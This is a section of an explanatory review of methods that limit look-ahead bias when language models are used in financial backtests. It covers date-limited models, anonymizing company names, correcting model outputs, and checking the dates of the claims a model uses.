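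### Training models on text up to a fixed date

A chronologically consistent model is trained only on text from before a fixed date. With a series of such models, a researcher can backtest over many years, making each forecast with a model trained on no text from after the forecast date.

In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve language models with yearly data cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. They sorted web pages by the date a program had copied them, because a page copied in 2015 cannot contain information from 2016, whatever date it displays. Each model has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

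The second stage of training, which teaches a model to follow instructions, can reintroduce later information. Developers usually use example questions and answers written by people or modern models, and these can reflect later events. Yan and colleagues also used a modern model to write their examples, but a program rejected any example containing words that were not in the source document, apart from connecting words such as "and" or "they". To check the cutoffs, they measured how well the 2020 model predicted the wording of company news. Its predictions became steadily worse for headlines after 2020, as expected if the cutoff had worked.

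To estimate how much later text inflates a backtest, Yan and colleagues asked models whether each of 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024 was good, neutral or bad for a company's share price. A simulated trader bought shares with good news and bet against those with bad news. In one version, a model with a training cutoff in the previous year rated each headline. In the other, the newest model rated all of them. The researchers ran the same comparison on two other families of date-limited models, PIT and ChronoGPT.

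| Model family | Sharpe ratio, previous year's model | Sharpe ratio, newest model |
|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, trained to follow instructions | 3.20 | 3.65 |
| DatedGPT, basic version | 0.78 | 1.27 |
| PIT, trained to follow instructions | 0.86 | 1.46 |
| PIT, basic version | 3.37 | 3.52 |
| ChronoGPT, trained to follow instructions | 0.59 | 1.22 |
| ChronoGPT, basic version | 0.18 | 0.18 |

For the main DatedGPT version, later text raised the Sharpe ratio by 14 percent. It also strengthened the link between ratings and next-day returns by 17 percent, from 0.283 to 0.330 percentage points of return per standard deviation of the rating.

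Yan and colleagues emphasize a larger figure, a "lookahead premium" of 0.264 points (t-statistic 10.65), from a regression that tests whether the newest model's rating adds information to the date-limited model's rating. Any second model of similar skill would add some information even without look-ahead, because two imperfect ratings of a headline usually predict better than one. The premium therefore does not show that look-ahead nearly doubles the effect of 0.283 measured without it, and the increases of 14 and 17 percent are better estimates of the inflation. Those increases may also include some ordinary improvement, since the newest model scores slightly higher on general tests. Training two models with the same cutoff on different samples of text would show how large a premium arises without look-ahead.

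Comparisons between models from different families are harder to interpret. *The Information Content of News Embeddings* (2026) reports a Sharpe ratio of 1.38 for a news-based strategy using a ChronoGPT model whose training text ends in 1999. The ratio was 1.79 with RoBERTa and 3.62 with Llama-2, both trained on later text. Llama-2's ratio may be higher because it learned about later events or because it is better at extracting information from news.

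The main drawback of date-limited models is that they are less capable. Training one DatedGPT model takes about 2,000 hours on one A100 graphics chip, which a university can afford. But the models score about 25 percent on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with four answer options per question, which is the same as guessing. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, argue that training a leading model for each cutoff would probably cost too much. There may also not be enough old text, since developers collected much of today's training data only recently.

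Yearly cutoffs also leave a model with out-of-date information. Training data that ends in 2019 would not include what happened after the Kodak headline, but it would also contain nothing about the COVID-19 pandemic, which every analyst knew about in July 2020. The model's score may therefore understate what a forecaster could have done at the time.

### Removing identifying details

Engelberg and colleagues proposed entity neutering, which lets researchers keep a modern model and change the text instead. One language model masks names and other identifying terms, then paraphrases the text. A separate model tries to identify the company, and the process repeats until that second model fails.

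According to a seminar abstract published by the Universidad de Chile, models identified the company in neutered text no more often than chance, in a sample of more than 500,000 financial news articles. For articles whose company the models could not identify, ratings from the original and neutered text agreed more than 90 percent of the time and predicted returns about equally well. This suggests that memory added little to the ratings of those articles and that neutering removed little useful information.

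Other tasks lose more from anonymization. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that lays off 10,000 employees. The layoffs could signal deeper trouble at a struggling retailer or careful cost management at a profitable technology company, but the two announcements look the same once the name and number are hidden. In the Kodak case, a loan of $765 million matters far more to a small company than to a giant one.

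Wu and colleagues measured how much useful information anonymization removes from earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors. They used calls from after the model's training cutoff, so a worse score on anonymized text could not be due to the removal of memorized outcomes. GPT-4o-mini read each call and estimated the chance that the rating agency S&P would downgrade the company's credit within a year. Estimates from anonymized calls predicted downgrades, but less well than estimates from the original text. When a regression included both, the anonymized estimate added no significant predictive power. Results were similar with larger models and with short news headlines.

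They express the loss with a simple model. If the two estimates have a correlation of *ρ* and the anonymized one contains no extra information, then

*share of variation explained by the anonymized estimate = ρ² × share explained by the original*

With a correlation of 0.8, for example, anonymizing would lose 36 percent of the explanatory power.

To find out what had changed, Wu and colleagues asked the model to rate ten credit risks and quote a passage in support of each rating. About 41 percent of the loss came from evidence that had disappeared or that the model had replaced with another passage. The rest came from cases where the model cited the same passage but judged the risk differently. Restoring numbers or the names of companies and people recovered more of the lost information than restoring place names.

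A drop in performance after anonymizing therefore doesn't measure look-ahead bias. Engelberg and colleagues treat the drop as an upper limit on the bias, which is reasonable if anonymizing removes the whole effect of the model's memory and doesn't help the model in some other way. But anonymizing can help the model, as it did when Glasserman and Lin hid company names in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023). Such an improvement shrinks the drop, which can then be smaller than the bias.

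When Wu and colleagues added calls from the year before the cutoff, neither version of the estimates predicted significantly better in that year than after it. There was little sign that memory improved predictions in this task, so anonymizing reduced accuracy with little benefit.

Anonymizing can also fail to hide the company. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes research in which models inferred masked company names and dates from small clues. Replacing "Kodak" with "the company" would probably not be enough if the article still mentions photographic film. Neutering tests whether models can still identify the company, but a stronger model than those used in the test might succeed where they failed. Even a model that cannot identify the company may recognize the period and recall how the whole market moved.

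*Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) suggests replacing identifying details with similar ones from another text instead of blanking them out. This keeps the text natural, but a model might then draw on training data about the wrong company.

### Correcting the output

Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, try to separate the news from the memory when the model produces its answer. Their method, FinCAD, runs the model twice for each word of the answer. One run has the financial data, and the other has only the company, the date and an instruction designed to bring out remembered outcomes. The method then combines the scores that the two runs give each possible next word:

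*corrected score = (1 + α) × score with the data − α × score from memory*

The strength of the correction, *α*, is higher on dates when the model is unusually confident about a company without seeing any data.

An invented Kodak example shows how much depends on the memory run. Suppose that the headline adds 1 to the score for "buy" relative to "sell" and memory adds 2. The normal score is 3, which corresponds to a 95 percent probability of buying. Without memory, it would be 1, or 73 percent. With *α* = 1, the correction gives:

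| Score from the memory run | Corrected score | Probability of buying |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 98% |
| 3 | 3 | 95% |
| 4 | 2 | 88% |
| 5 | 1 | 73% |

If the memory run reproduces the memory at its normal strength, 2, the correction makes the model more confident, because it doubles the effect of the headline and leaves the effect of memory unchanged. The correction gives the answer the model would give without the memory only if the memory run scores 5. FinCAD automatically searches for the instruction that makes the model recall past share movements most accurately, which may produce a strong memory score but doesn't guarantee the right one. In three cases that Li and colleagues examined, strong corrections, with *α* between 2.4 and 3.0, did not change the number of shares bought.

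FinCAD was tested on shares of five very large companies from 2010 to 2020. The table shows what $100,000 became when the model Qwen2.5-14B made the trades.

| Company | Holding the shares throughout | Model | Model with FinCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $1,379,000 | $1,089,000 | $237,000 |
| Microsoft | $654,000 | $652,000 | $255,000 |
| Apple | $1,106,000 | $982,000 | $806,000 |
| Netflix | $4,075,000 | $2,572,000 | $1,491,000 |
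| Amazon | $1,355,000 | $1,237,000 | $889,000 |

On data from 2025, after the model's cutoff, FinCAD left three of the five results unchanged and slightly improved the other two. This is consistent with FinCAD removing the model's memory without affecting its other skills. The lower results for 2010 to 2020 don't prove this, because almost any correction that made the model hold these shares less often would have reduced its profit. Even before the correction, the model had earned less than someone who held the shares throughout.

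Li and colleagues also compared how eleven models ranked in 2010–2020 and in 2025 when trading a fund that tracks the S&P 500. FinCAD raised the average rank correlation between the two periods from 0.779 to 0.846, while anonymizing lowered it to 0.547. FinCAD's improvement disappeared when they left out Qwen2.5-14B, and the comparison used one run per model and a single later year, so it is modest evidence in FinCAD's favour.

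Merchant and Levy's method, from December 2025, also corrects the scores without retraining the large model. It uses two small models, one trained further on the information to forget and the other on information to keep:

*corrected score = large model's score + α × (score of the "keep" model − score of the "forget" model)*

In the Kodak example, if the "forget" model gives a score of 2 and the "keep" model gives 0, the corrected score with *α* = 1 is 3 + (0 − 2) = 1, which is the score based on the headline alone. The formula can remove the memory's effect without exaggerating the headline's, provided the small models reproduce the memory at the same strength as the large one.

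Merchant and Levy tested the correction on 41 company takeovers that a large Gemma model could usually recall and a small one could not. When asked which companies a buyer might consider acquiring in the following year, the large model named the remembered targets significantly less often with the correction. Its MMLU score fell from 77.9 to 77.6 percent with the correction, and to 75.1 percent with an alternative that blocks certain words entirely.

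This shows that the method can suppress a list of known facts. A backtest needs to suppress everything the model knows from after a given date, including facts that nobody thought to list. A second experiment, on airline shares, reduced the influence of the companies' 2014 to 2016 results in favour of those from 2022 to 2024. That is useful for removing outdated opinions, but a backtest needs to suppress the later information and keep the earlier.

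Running two 4-billion-parameter models alongside one with 27 billion adds about 30 percent to the computation. Merchant and Levy warn that the correction can become unstable if the small models format their answers differently from the large one. Both their method and FinCAD need the scores the model assigns to possible next words, which many commercial services don't provide.

### Checking claims instead of relying on instructions

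The easiest remedy is to tell the model to assume a given date and ignore everything later. This depends on the model correctly identifying which facts were public by that date. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* cites research in which models typically treated economic figures as available before their release. Sarkar and Vafa also discuss the limitations of such instructions in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*.

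Zhang and colleagues built a system called TimeSPEC that checks the dates from outside:

1. The model searches for pages from before the forecast date and writes a draft forecast with reasons.
2. A supervising program splits the reasons into separate claims and searches for the date when each became public.
3. If any claim is too late, the system looks for older evidence and writes a new draft.
4. The supervisor checks the claims in the new draft.
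5. A final step makes the forecast from only the question and the claims that passed.

One test compared TimeSPEC with simpler methods on 1,942 yes-or-no questions that had resolved before the models' cutoffs. In a harder test, the model had to rank shares by their returns over the six months from 1 December 2019, a date before the public knew of COVID-19. The table gives results for Qwen3.5-35B. The leaked share is measured as in the test with search, and accuracy is 100 percent minus the average squared error.

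| Method | Questions: leaked share | Questions: accuracy | Shares: leaked share | Shares: rank correlation with actual returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction about the date | 5.2% | 80.5% | 26.0% | 0.41 |
| Model also reviews its own reasons | 1.6% | 79.9% | 10.3% | 0.20 |
| Date-filtered search, no checking | 13.1% | 85.4% | 73.3% | 0.45 |
| TimeSPEC | 1.8% | 83.9% | 12.2% | 0.23 |

When only instructed to ignore later information, the model ranked stocks better than would be expected without knowledge of the pandemic. TimeSPEC roughly halved both the correlation between predicted and actual rankings and the proportion of leaked information. On ordinary questions, it reduced leakage about as much as self-review did, but its search for evidence from before the forecast date made the forecasts more accurate.

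Strict checking has little effect on accuracy when evidence from before the forecast date is enough to make the prediction. In predictions of US Supreme Court decisions, TimeSPEC cut the leaked share from 11.7 to 5.9 percent without reducing accuracy. However, its extra searches and repeated drafts make each forecast slower and more expensive.

By Zhang and colleagues' own measure, 12 percent of the reasoning behind TimeSPEC's share rankings still came from later information, so their claim that an honest analyst could have produced the rankings before the pandemic goes too far. The check also covers only the reasons the model writes down. In the Kodak case, a model that has memorized the rise could justify buying by citing the size of the loan, which was public on 28 July. Every claim would pass the check, even though the memorized rise had determined which claims the model made. The final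 step has the same weakness because it uses a model whose weights still contain the outcome.

Instructions alone can make a leak harder to notice. A researcher who looked only at what GPT-5 claimed to know in the tests by Qian and colleagues might wrongly conclude that giving the model a past date had stopped it from using later information.

### Choosing a remedy

In *Lookahead Bias in Large Language Models*, Engelberg, He and colleagues (2026) treat changing the text and changing the model as complementary. They argue that researchers must check in each application whether look-ahead bias matters, and that this requires a benchmark free of the bias.

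When a question has many outcomes after a model's release, those outcomes are the best benchmark because they test the model people want to use. Date-limited models suit long histories and simple tasks such as rating headlines. If a task needs both a long history and a strong model, no current method completely prevents later information from leaking in. Among the partial remedies, neutering seems best when the text stays informative without names and numbers, and TimeSPEC seems best when the forecaster has to search for evidence. Output correction is better for checking how much a result depends on the model's memory than for producing corrected returns.

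Neutering removes both hindsight and useful information, and comparing a modern model with a date-limited one can separate the two effects. Suppose a date-limited model's ratings predict returns with an effect of 0.28 points on the original headlines and 0.22 on neutered ones. The model has no memorized outcomes, so the 0.06 drop can't come from removing them. If a modern model's effect drops by 0.10 on the same headlines, from 0.36 to 0.26, subtracting 0.06 leaves about 0.04 that would be due to hindsight. This assumes that both models lose the same amount of information when names are removed, which the researcher could check on headlines from after the modern model's cutoff.
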